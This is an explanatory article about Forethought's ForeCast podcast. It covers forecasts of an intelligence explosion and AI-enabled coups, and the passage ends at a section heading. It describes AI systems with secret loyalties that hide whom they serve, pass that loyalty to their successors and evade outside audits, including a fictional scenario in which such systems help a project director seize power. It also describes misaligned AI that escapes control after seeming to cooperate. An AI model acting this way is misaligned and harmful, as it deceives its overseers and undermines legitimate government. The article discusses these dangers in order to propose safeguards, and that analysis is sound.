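# ForeCast, Forethought's podcast on the intelligence explosion, AI-enabled coups and better futures

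## What is ForeCast, and who speaks on it?

*ForeCast* is Forethought's podcast of long interviews about how advanced AI might change the world and what people could do about it beforehand. It began with a one-minute trailer on 17 February 2025. By mid-November 2026, Forethought had released 27 full interviews, some with its own researchers and some with philosophers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists from elsewhere. The speakers keep returning to three scenarios: AI speeds up its own development, a small group uses AI to seize power, or humanity survives but its future falls far short of what it could have been.

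### Forethought

Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford. Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024, using the legal and administrative structure left over from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an older organization that MacAskill had also been involved in. They announced it in March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In that post Forethought called itself an "AI macrostrategy" group, meaning roughly that it studies the largest questions about how AI is changing society rather than the engineering of particular systems. Two wealthy donors, whom the founders did not name, were funding the work at the time, and a commenter on the post objected to their anonymity.

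On Forethought's *About us* page, the staff write that once AI can substitute for human researchers, they expect "a century's worth of progress compressed into years". Most of the research agenda depends on this forecast. If progress is slower, governments and courts will have time to adapt in the ordinary way, and many of the problems Forethought studies will lose their urgency.

In 2025 the founders set out two lines of work. One concerns the problems that very fast progress would cause: new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies, the rights of digital beings and the danger of dictatorship. The other concerns how to reach a really good future, rather than just avoid catastrophe. By August 2026, according to Forethought's *Careers* page, the researchers had also modelled how fast AI, technology and industry might grow, and studied how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. One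 staff member works on putting the ideas into practice, for instance by helping AI companies develop ways to audit their models for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve someone other than the apparent user) and by working with think tanks on draft legislation.

MacAskill is a philosopher, one of the founders of effective altruism and the author of *What We Owe the Future*, a book on our obligations to future generations. He is a senior research fellow at Forethought and the main author of *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future might be if humanity survives.

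Davidson holds the same title. He says on his website that his two recent themes are coups that humans carry out with AI and how long it might take to get from broadly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The main host is Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, according to its *Re-introducing ForeCast* post. He has also co-hosted another interview podcast, *Hear This Idea*. Before Forethought, he worked at Longview Philanthropy and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Forethought's founders cite as a model for their own group. He does not host every episode. In July 2026, Davidson interviewed Avi Parrack, a physics PhD student then doing research at Forethought, about data centres in orbit.

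### Five ideas the guests take for granted

The founders describe their intended readers as "wonk-y folks" in think tanks, companies and government, and the interviews assume a certain vocabulary.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. People disagree about exactly where the line falls, but such a system could take over the desk work of a lawyer, a programmer or a chemist rather than just help with it. *Superintelligence* means AI that is much better than the best humans at intellectual work.

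*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It is hard because developers train modern systems by rewarding good results, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn to produce them in training without learning the goal behind them. A system with the wrong goal is *misaligned*.

In an *AI takeover*, a misaligned AI system escapes human control, perhaps after seeming to cooperate for a long time, and ends up in charge. Many researchers fear this from systems far more capable than a chatbot, which would only be a nuisance if its goals were slightly wrong.

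*Existential risk* is the broader category, covering human extinction and any other disaster that permanently wrecks humanity's prospects. Candidates include AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A dictator would not need a misaligned AI to establish such a regime, because a perfectly obedient one would be enough. This is a large part of why so much of the podcast is not about alignment. The founders wrote in their launch post that they tend to think many problems outside alignment are "particularly neglected".

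An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress becomes very fast. Suppose a company has a system that can do the work of its research staff, and can run many copies of it at once, day and night. The copies find better ways to train AI, the company uses these to build a better system, and copies of that system do the next round of research. Each round could be quicker than the one before, or slower, because the easy discoveries run out. The outcome depends on how hard research gets, which the guests argue about at length. In March 2025 Forethought's founders thought AI might well be doing most AI research within two to eight years.

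### Interviews and narrations

On 14 November 2026 the feed of Forethought's *ForeCast* held 101 items, far more than the 27 counted here. Nearly all the others are articles read aloud. Perrin Walker narrates those labelled "[Article]", and computer voices supplied by a company called Type III Audio read the larger number labelled "[AI Narration]". A few essays are available in both versions, including the introduction to *Better Futures*, which lasts fifteen minutes in Walker's reading and eleven in the computer voice. In a fifteen-minute bonus item from October 2025, Forethought advertises research jobs and a new colleague, Mia Taylor, describes working there. It contains a short interview, but the count of 27 leaves it out because it is a recruitment notice.

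Narrations in the feed generally carry the date of the original article, so the oldest items appear to come from January 2024, more than a year before the trailer. A conversation and a narration can also share a title. "Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" is both a conversation with Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, and a reading of the paper she wrote with MacAskill.

Interviews typically come out soon after a new paper. Hadshar's came out the day after her paper, and Davidson's first came out the same day as his. But Davidson came on to discuss how to prevent AI-enabled coups four months after the paper on them, and in July 2026 he and MacAskill recorded what the episode notes call an "informal conversation about early-stage research in progress". Claims from such a conversation deserve less weight than claims from a finished paper, even when the same two people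 make them.

Forethought links to a full transcript in the notes for each interview and has posted some of the interviews as videos on YouTube. In one episode, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, spoke with Moorhouse about whether AI could help solve philosophical problems. To protect Dai's privacy, Forethought released an AI reading of an edited transcript instead of the recording, so the wording may differ from what he said.

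In the table, (F) marks Forethought's own researchers. The guest order on the *ForeCast* page of Rephonic, a podcast directory, places Dai and then Damon Binder between mid-April and early July 2026. On 19 November, the same page still listed the 10 November conversation as the newest item.

| Date | Guests | Subject | Length (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2025 | Rose Hadshar (F) | Intelsat, the satellite consortium, as a model for governing AGI | 1:07 |
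| 18 Mar 2025 | Will MacAskill (F) | Preparing for an intelligence explosion | 1:51 |
| 26 Mar 2025 | Tom Davidson (F) | Whether automated AI research would run away on better software alone | 1:20 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Lizka Vaintrob (F) | AI tools that could reduce existential risk | 1:15 |
| 16 Jun 2025 | Toby Ord | The cost of scaling AI; scientific moratoria | 2:55 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Peter Salib, Simon Goldstein | Legal rights for AI as a safety measure | 1:54 |
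| 4 Aug 2025 | Will MacAskill (F) | *Better Futures*: flourishing and survival | 2:54 |
| 17 Aug 2025 | Tom Davidson (F) | Preventing AI-enabled coups | 2:14 |
| 28 Aug 2025 | Cullen O'Keefe | AI agents that obey the law | 1:24 |
| 9 Sep 2025 | Raymond Douglas | Gradual disempowerment: people losing influence without a coup | 1:45 |
| 25 Sep 2025 | David Duvenaud | Politics after automation | 1:31 |
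| 28 Nov 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Consciousness and competition | 2:08 |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Rose Hadshar (F), Nora Ammann | Checks and balances | 1:23 |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Lukas Finnveden | Making deals with misaligned AI | 1:12 |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Tom Davidson (F), Will MacAskill (F) | The industrial explosion: very fast physical growth | 2:53 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Rose Hadshar (F) | An international AGI project | 1:22 |
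| 11 Feb 2026 | Sam Hammond | Liberal democracy after AGI | 1:40 |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Phil Trammell | Automation and inequality | 1:23 |
| 15 Apr 2026 | Rose Hadshar (F), Owen Cotton-Barratt | AI tools for reasoning and coordination | 1:27 |
| Apr–Jul 2026 | Wei Dai | AI and philosophy | — |
| Apr–Jul 2026 | Damon Binder | The speed of growth after AGI | — |
| 7 Jul 2026 | Avi Parrack (F) | Data centres in space | 1:41 |
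| 30 Jul 2026 | Tom Davidson (F), Will MacAskill (F) | Whether donors should save their money | 1:26 |
| 31 Jul 2026 | Peter Salib, Simon Goldstein | Markets and democracy in the far future | 2:27 |
| 4 Sep 2026 | Matthew Adelstein | Handing the biggest decisions to AI | 1:14 |
| 17 Oct 2026 | Will MacAskill (F), Mia Taylor (F) | Philanthropy during and after an intelligence explosion | 1:08 |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Avi Parrack (formerly F), Tom Davidson (F) | American dominance in space launch | 2:06 |

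### How far outside are the outsiders?

Fourteen of the 27 interviews feature at least one of Forethought's own researchers, and the other thirteen have only outside guests. At least one of MacAskill, Davidson and Hadshar appears in twelve of those fourteen; MacAskill and Davidson have each been a guest five times, and Hadshar four. The balance between staff and outside guests has hardly changed, with staff appearing in seven of fourteen interviews in 2025 and seven of thirteen in 2026.

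The outsiders come from a range of professions. Salib teaches law at Houston, and Goldstein teaches philosophy at Hong Kong. Duvenaud is a computer scientist at Toronto, Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, on the written principles meant to shape the character of its model Claude.

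The guests are less varied in whom they work with, and six of the thirteen outside interviews involve somebody with a working tie to Forethought. Adelstein had been a visiting scholar there, and Goldstein was a visiting senior scholar by the time of his second interview. Finnveden works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but is also a Forethought research affiliate and wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups with Davidson and Hadshar. Trammell co-wrote a supplement to *Better Futures* with MacAskill, and Forethought counts Ord and Carlsmith among its collaborators. Douglas had also given a seminar at Forethought before he came on the show. These ties are not improper, and they are to be expected in a small field, but they make agreement among several guests weaker evidence than agreement among independent people would be.

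Moorhouse is in a similar position. He wrote "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" with MacAskill, and Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page lists two of the *Better Futures* essays, "No Easy Eutopia" and "Convergence and Compromise", as their joint work. MacAskill was the guest for episodes on both projects. It helps that an interviewer who co-wrote the argument knows its difficult steps, but he is not the person most likely to think the whole approach is mistaken.

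Still, the show's speakers do disagree. Forethought's staff insist that they have no house views, and they disagree in public. In a comment under the launch post, one team member doubted that work on gradual disempowerment was worth much, but added that Moorhouse and Davidson were "pretty worried" about it. Salib and Goldstein argued against MacAskill's way of thinking about the long-run future in their second appearance. When Adelstein proposed that humanity leave its most important decisions to AI, Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could check their own philosophical reasoning well enough for the plan to work.

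## How fast do the guests think AI could change the world?

Most of the guests' worries become urgent only if AI speeds up science and industry far beyond what governments are used to. The guests give several separate reasons to expect that. MacAskill's is the least exotic because it does not require AI to improve itself.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill came on the show on 18 March 2025 to discuss *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse. The paper illustrates how fast AI could change the world by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In the paper's version, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

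Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to match the work of all AI systems. The chips available for running AI models were multiplying about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let the number of AI researchers, measured this way, grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI does very little research. But if AI ever does as much research as humans do, and the trend holds, it will be doing 25 times as much a year later.

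More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. The easy discoveries go first, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a rise in total research effort of about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which comes to about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which does not fit fivefold growth. The argument works with the smaller number.)

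The argument is weakest on when these changes would begin. They can't happen until AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, and the paper offers only a judgment that this is likely within two decades and could come well within one.

Research also needs laboratories, drug trials and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for it. They reply that AI could plan experiments very carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth of progress would still be possible with medicine at a standstill if mathematics and computer science advanced enough. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the headline less impressive, because most people who hear "a century of progress" expect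 medical cures as well as theorems. No measurement supports the allowance for experiments, a factor of about ten, and it deserves more scrutiny than the growth rates.

### When better software leads to still better software

Davidson's episode of 26 March 2025 covers a faster and less certain process, a *software intelligence explosion*, which better algorithms drive without any additional chips. He discussed a paper on the subject that he wrote with Daniel Eth.

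Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If *r* is 2, that is only about 1.4 times as much, so AI that does research twice as fast finishes sooner. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

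If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Small differences in r therefore matter a lot, and r is hard to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that, across several kinds of software, doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. It puts the chance of an accelerating feedback loop at roughly even. Davidson's median guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which implies an r of about 1.25. He thinks it could take as few as two doublings (an r of 2) or more than ten (an r barely above 1).

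Other people who have looked at the data are less confident. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models that fall on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty. Calculating r requires knowing how much research went in and how much improvement came out, and the available measures of both are poor. An r of 1.25 is close enough to 1 that a modest error in either measure would reverse the conclusion.

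#### Would the chips run out?

Even with a favourable r, AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas, and the scenario holds the supply of chips fixed. Davidson calls this the best objection, and he answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published nine days after the episode. He uses a standard formula from economics:

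Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is the thinking that AI researchers supply. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and compute is fixed at 1, Y can't rise above 2^(1/|ρ|), however many researchers are added. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had borrowed a value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, which limits progress to about six times today's pace. With a value of −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's pace.

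Davidson has many replies. One is that economists estimated ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while the scenario applies the formula across many orders of magnitude. Another is that their data cover increases in the number of workers, while an intelligence explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. His most interesting reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so an input that the sceptic treats as fixed is growing.

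A sceptic can answer that researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that the number of those does not grow. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which left the world able to run fewer and fewer such experiments. This is a good answer, but his claim that a ceiling below ten is "implausible" has weaker support. It rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

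He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case scarce compute would hardly slow the early stages but might well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone produces a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) The "roughly even" chance in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper is for something weaker, a feedback loop that accelerates at all.

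#### Retraining and data

AI companies also need time to train each new generation of models, about three months in early 2025. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models smarter. The pace of progress would then double after about six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration would take roughly 20% longer.

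That assumes training gets shorter gradually, before AI takes over the research. If automation comes suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days, the explosion takes about 16 months instead of five in one version of Davidson's spreadsheet model. He concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training times fall first or companies find large gains that need no retraining.

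Training data could be another obstacle. Models learn from human-written text and expert examples, and people cannot supply examples of work better than their own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that this would slow an explosion, but points out that reinforcement learning already produces data of superhuman quality. Davidson told the AI news site Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told the same publication that data would definitely slow an explosion, because AI first needs data to master researching new models. Both sides expect a delay but differ over whether money can shorten it to months.

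### Paying for every answer

Davidson's model is about improving algorithms. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, spent much of his episode of 16 June 2025 on a different source of progress, *inference scaling*, which means using more compute when a model answers a question rather than during training. For instance, a model might write a much longer chain of reasoning, or many copies might work on the same problem. According to Forethought's episode notes, Ord also discussed how to interpret the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

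This affects how fast an intelligence explosion could be. A company trains a model once and can then run many copies cheaply. But if the best results come from long, expensive thinking, the company must pay for that thinking every time, and a fixed stock of chips supports fewer first-rate AI researchers than a simple count of copies would suggest. Compute then limits the AI researchers' thinking as well as their experiments.

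Newer evidence is more favourable to rapid progress. In a November 2026 article in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, James Tillman writes that inference scaling has probably already sped up the growth of AI's general abilities. Early reasoning models gained nothing from thinking for longer on a task than they had in training. Some recent ones seem to keep improving far past that point, an ability Tillman thinks companies have begun to master only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. With such a model, a company could use a huge amount of compute on one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without first training the model on many problems of that size. Tillman therefore expects the most impressive abilities to advance faster and dangerous ones to become harder to rule out in tests.

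A speed-up of this kind does not establish the value of r. Some of it comes from using more compute on each answer, whereas r concerns only gains in software. A large influx of AI research labour would also speed up progress for a while even if r were below 1, until the growing difficulty of finding further gains slowed it.

### Factories that build factories

All this could happen inside data centres while the rest of the economy looked much the same. In the *industrial explosion*, AI and robots build more robots, factories and power stations with little human labour. At present, a second factory needs a second workforce to be of much use. If robots can do the work, the number of available people no longer limits industry's growth.

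According to Forethought's notes, Davidson and MacAskill discussed on 22 January 2026 why the case for a self-reinforcing process is stronger for physical industry than for software, and why the industrial case gets about 1% of the attention. One reason it is stronger is that doubling the efficiency of software takes new discoveries, which get harder to make, while doubling the number of robot factories only requires building more of the same factories, at least until materials or energy run short.

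The two also discussed the case for an economy that doubles every week. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with the economy, it would take thirteen weekly doublings, or about three months, to use nearly all of that sunlight. Growth at this speed could therefore last only briefly unless industry moved into space.

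Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates much slower growth. According to Forethought's notes on his 2026 episode, he explained how he gets "roughly annual doubling" from input–output tables. National statistics offices publish these tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel, electricity and freight that go into a given value of machinery. Binder uses them to estimate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free.

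In a made-up economy with a single industry, buildings and machines worth 100 produce 80 a year, and 10 of that replaces what wears out. If robots run everything and the remaining 70 all goes into more buildings and machines, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about a year. If households consume half of the 70, doubling takes about two years. An input–output table allows the same calculation for a whole economy, where industries such as steel and power need each other's output.

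The gap between a week and a year comes mostly from what each figure assumes about technology. Input–output tables describe production with today's cement works and rolling mills. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, so an economy that doubled weekly would have to build with something else. Fast copying is physically possible, since some bacteria divide in under an hour and duckweed can double in a few days. Binder and Moorhouse discussed which organisms replicate fastest, but no existing industrial economy can copy itself the way they do. Binder's figure requires capable robots and a great deal of investment. The weekly figure also requires technology that does not exist, so it deserves much less confidence.

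Vasco Grilo, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Binder shows only that such growth is possible, not that it is likely. The objection seems right about Binder's tables, which don't show whether people will choose to reinvest most of their output in factories or whether voters will tolerate the construction. Binder argues for likelihood separately, saying that competition makes restraint unstable because a country that holds back falls behind one that does not. He also says that his estimate allows for heavy regulation. Competition is a good reason to expect somebody to try, but rivals can also reach agreements or obstruct each other, and an estimate of what an economy could do doesn't include the odds of that.

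### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson published an economic analysis of this question in August 2025, and he and MacAskill returned to it in January 2026. If a country with a fifth of world output started doubling its output every year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would have nearly half of world output after two years and almost seven-eighths after five, without conquering anybody.

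Suppose the others copy the technology after two years and then also double every year. The leader keeps its half but gains no more. A temporary lead turns into dominance only if growth is *superexponential*, meaning that the doubling time shrinks as the economy gets larger. The leader, with the larger economy, then keeps growing faster than its rivals, so its share continues to rise even after they copy the technology. Growth could speed up in this way because, for example, a larger economy can pay for more research.

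The model is simple, and in practice other countries could resist a fast-growing economy. It would need imported minerals and equipment, which worried neighbours could refuse to sell. They could also steal its technology or threaten war. Davidson and MacAskill also discussed whether authoritarian states would have a structural advantage. Such a state can hold down consumption and override local opposition to a new power plant, and both would help its economy double faster.

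### Launch capacity and the race into space

If energy and land on Earth limit growth, whoever can leave Earth cheaply has an advantage. Avi Parrack's first episode, on 7 July 2026, was about putting data centres in orbit. Solar panels there can get almost constant sunlight, and construction faces no local opposition. The drawbacks are the cost of launching the hardware, the difficulty of repairing it, and the need to shed all its heat by radiation, since there is no air to carry it away.

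Parrack returned with Davidson on 10 November 2026 to discuss what the United States might do with its lead in rockets. According to Forethought's notes, SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. They considered whether the United States could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion. They also discussed the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence system, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do that but refrain from using it.

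The 99% figure would fall once another country flew a comparable rocket. The conversation also covered how rivals could jam or hack satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or strike the launch sites. Arriving first might give a more durable advantage. The early entrant can claim scarce orbital slots and learn from more attempts, and in time it could build with material found in space. The first country to do that could expand its industry there without launching most of it from Earth, so launch capacity would matter much less.

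## How could a few people use AI to take power, and what would stop them?

If one country could outgrow or outgun all the others, it would matter a great deal who ran it. Davidson returned to *ForeCast* on 17 August 2025 to discuss AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI instead of human supporters. According to Forethought's notes, the conversation was about "concrete mitigations". These mitigations respond to an argument that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had already made in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

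### People who can refuse

Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working, and most of the population to put up with the new rulers, and any of these people could refuse.

A coup can take surprisingly few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues mention 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain why so few can be enough. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station, announce that the army is with them, and rely on nobody contradicting them so that the claim seems true.

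Military coups rarely work in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots would have whatever loyalties their builders gave them. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview The Cognitive Revolution reposted from another show, Davidson stressed that the big change comes when AI can replace people completely, since a general whose soldiers merely use AI still needs the soldiers.

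Replacing people would also protect the new rulers afterwards. Davidson described on AXRP how a military government in Ghana gave up power because so much of society disliked the way it ran the country. But if machines can do everybody's work, a general strike would do the rulers little harm, and they could even discard the allies who helped them.

Coups can also be slow. In an *executive coup*, a head of state removes the limits on their own power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over several decades. Even AI that controls no weapons could help such a leader by replacing officials who might refuse an order or leak it.

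### Whom would the AI obey?

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is *singular loyalties*, where a leader openly has AI systems built to obey the leader above the law or the institution. A president could demand this of a robot army as its commander-in-chief. Davidson said in the interview on The Cognitive Revolution that this would go against the principles of the US constitution, but that he wasn't sure it would be illegal, because nobody had legislated for such technology. Haste could also lead to singular loyalties. In one of the paper's examples, a military facing a dangerous rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

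*Secret loyalties* are harder to oppose than open ones, which legislators can see and object to. An AI with a secret loyalty behaves like a spy, hiding whom it really serves. The authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to instill one. AI systems that develop their own successors could pass a secret loyalty on to them, so the best time to catch it might be long before any army buys the product. In April 2025 the authors thought it would still be very difficult for anyone to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without being noticed.

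Davidson also doubts whether a hidden loyalty could spread through an army. He told AXRP that an automated military would contain hundreds of different AI systems, and that contractors might well check the designs for flaws. It might be impossible for one person to secretly control them all.

The remaining danger is *exclusive access*, in which only a few people can use the most powerful AI. They could use it to plan a political campaign, hack into military systems or design weapons. Rising costs could drive out smaller developers, and a government might merge the rest for security. Inside a company, researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, senior executives may be the only people with access.

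The paper acknowledges that the evidence on whether AI development will become concentrated is mixed. A database of the most expensive AI models lists four groups for 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. The paper still argues that concentration is likely, partly because the first company to automate its research could increase its lead over the others. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated.

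### Project Prometheus

One of the paper's fictional scenarios combines all of this. In 2030 the US government merges the country's most advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that obey only him.

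Reeves then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does so, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them technically. The military fills up with drones, tanks and communication networks loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

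Reeves succeeds largely because there is no second project. Davidson suggested on AXRP that two companies with separately trained AI could audit each other's systems. One company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down, so Reeves would have to corrupt both. The story also assumes that dozens of research teams lose their jobs to machines that obey one man, and that none of them persuades Congress to investigate.

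### How likely does Davidson think it is?

Davidson gave his best-known estimate in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview published that July, which The Cognitive Revolution later reposted. When the host, Gus Docker, asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, Davidson replied, "I would guess it's 10% or something." He was thinking about the United States, and he put the risk from existing political trends without AI at around 2%. The Future of Life Institute's chapter list mentions estimates for five and 30 years, but Davidson gave no number for five. He said he would see no risk within five years if AI could not speed up its own development.

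He gave AXRP the same 10% for the United States in August, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup might depend on two uncertainties, whether a powerful person would do something so egregious and whether the technical side would work. He gave each a probability of about 40%, which makes 16% together. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a president might try.

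### Who would have to act?

Davidson and colleagues propose a long list of safeguards. The most important are these:

| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must obey the law and refuse to help with coups | AI companies, in the documents they train models to follow | Strict rules also block legitimate work, and loose ones leave loopholes |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI companies, which would have to open their data and code to outsiders | The company may have much better AI than its auditors |
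| Security that binds even senior executives | AI companies | It slows research, and executives can order its removal |
| Several suppliers of military AI, with no one person in command of too much of it | Governments and armed forces | All the suppliers may rely on the same company's AI to design their products |
| Sharing powerful AI with legislators, auditors and employees | AI companies and governments | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |
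| Openness about what AI can do and who is using it, with protection for whistleblowers | AI companies and legislatures | Automation leaves fewer employees to notice anything wrong |

An audit's success depends heavily on how much the auditors can see. In one experiment, teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

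The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that even a removable obstacle helps, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. They also argue that some protections, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, can't be changed without both parties' consent.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested that last argument. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the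 Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case". The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld".

So the government could not force Anthropic to agree to its terms, but it could penalize the company for refusing. That makes contracts a weaker safeguard than the paper suggests. The appeals court majority also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument is close to the paper's concern about secret loyalties, and it has some merit, since a company that can make its AI refuse an unlawful order can also make it refuse a lawful one. Legislation would be a better place to set the limits,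 but only a legislature that wants to restrain the executive would pass it.

### AI that obeys the law

Another option is to build the limits into the AI. On 28 August 2025 Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, discussed his work on designing AI agents to obey human laws. A soldier can refuse an order to arrest the legislature, and automation would remove that check unless the AI also followed the law and refused the order, whoever gave it.

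But people in power can change the law. By the late stages of an executive coup, much of what the leader does may be legal, or the leader's own judges may declare it legal. An AI that follows the law would then help enforce it. Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup than against a slow one. Davidson and colleagues add a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, but somebody still has to decide what counts as partisan.

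Interpreting the AI's rules is another difficulty. If the AI follows what the people who wrote the rules intended, they gain too much power. If it defers to a court or committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole. The paper recommends searching for as many hard cases as possible in advance and testing the AI on them. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that AI might predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

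Filan had the opposite worry, that AI could make a country too stable. He noted that the United States exists because colonists broke British law. Davidson agreed that requiring AI to follow the law, even in a carefully designed way, might lock in too much of the status quo, and that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

In February 2026, Sam Hammond raised the related problem that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian", according to Forethought's notes. People tolerate many laws partly because the police rarely enforce them. He also described a "distributed denial of service" problem for courts and regulators, borrowing the term for overwhelming a website with traffic. If AI makes lawsuits and complaints almost free to produce, courts and regulators could be too busy to restrain the powerful.

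### Losing power without a coup

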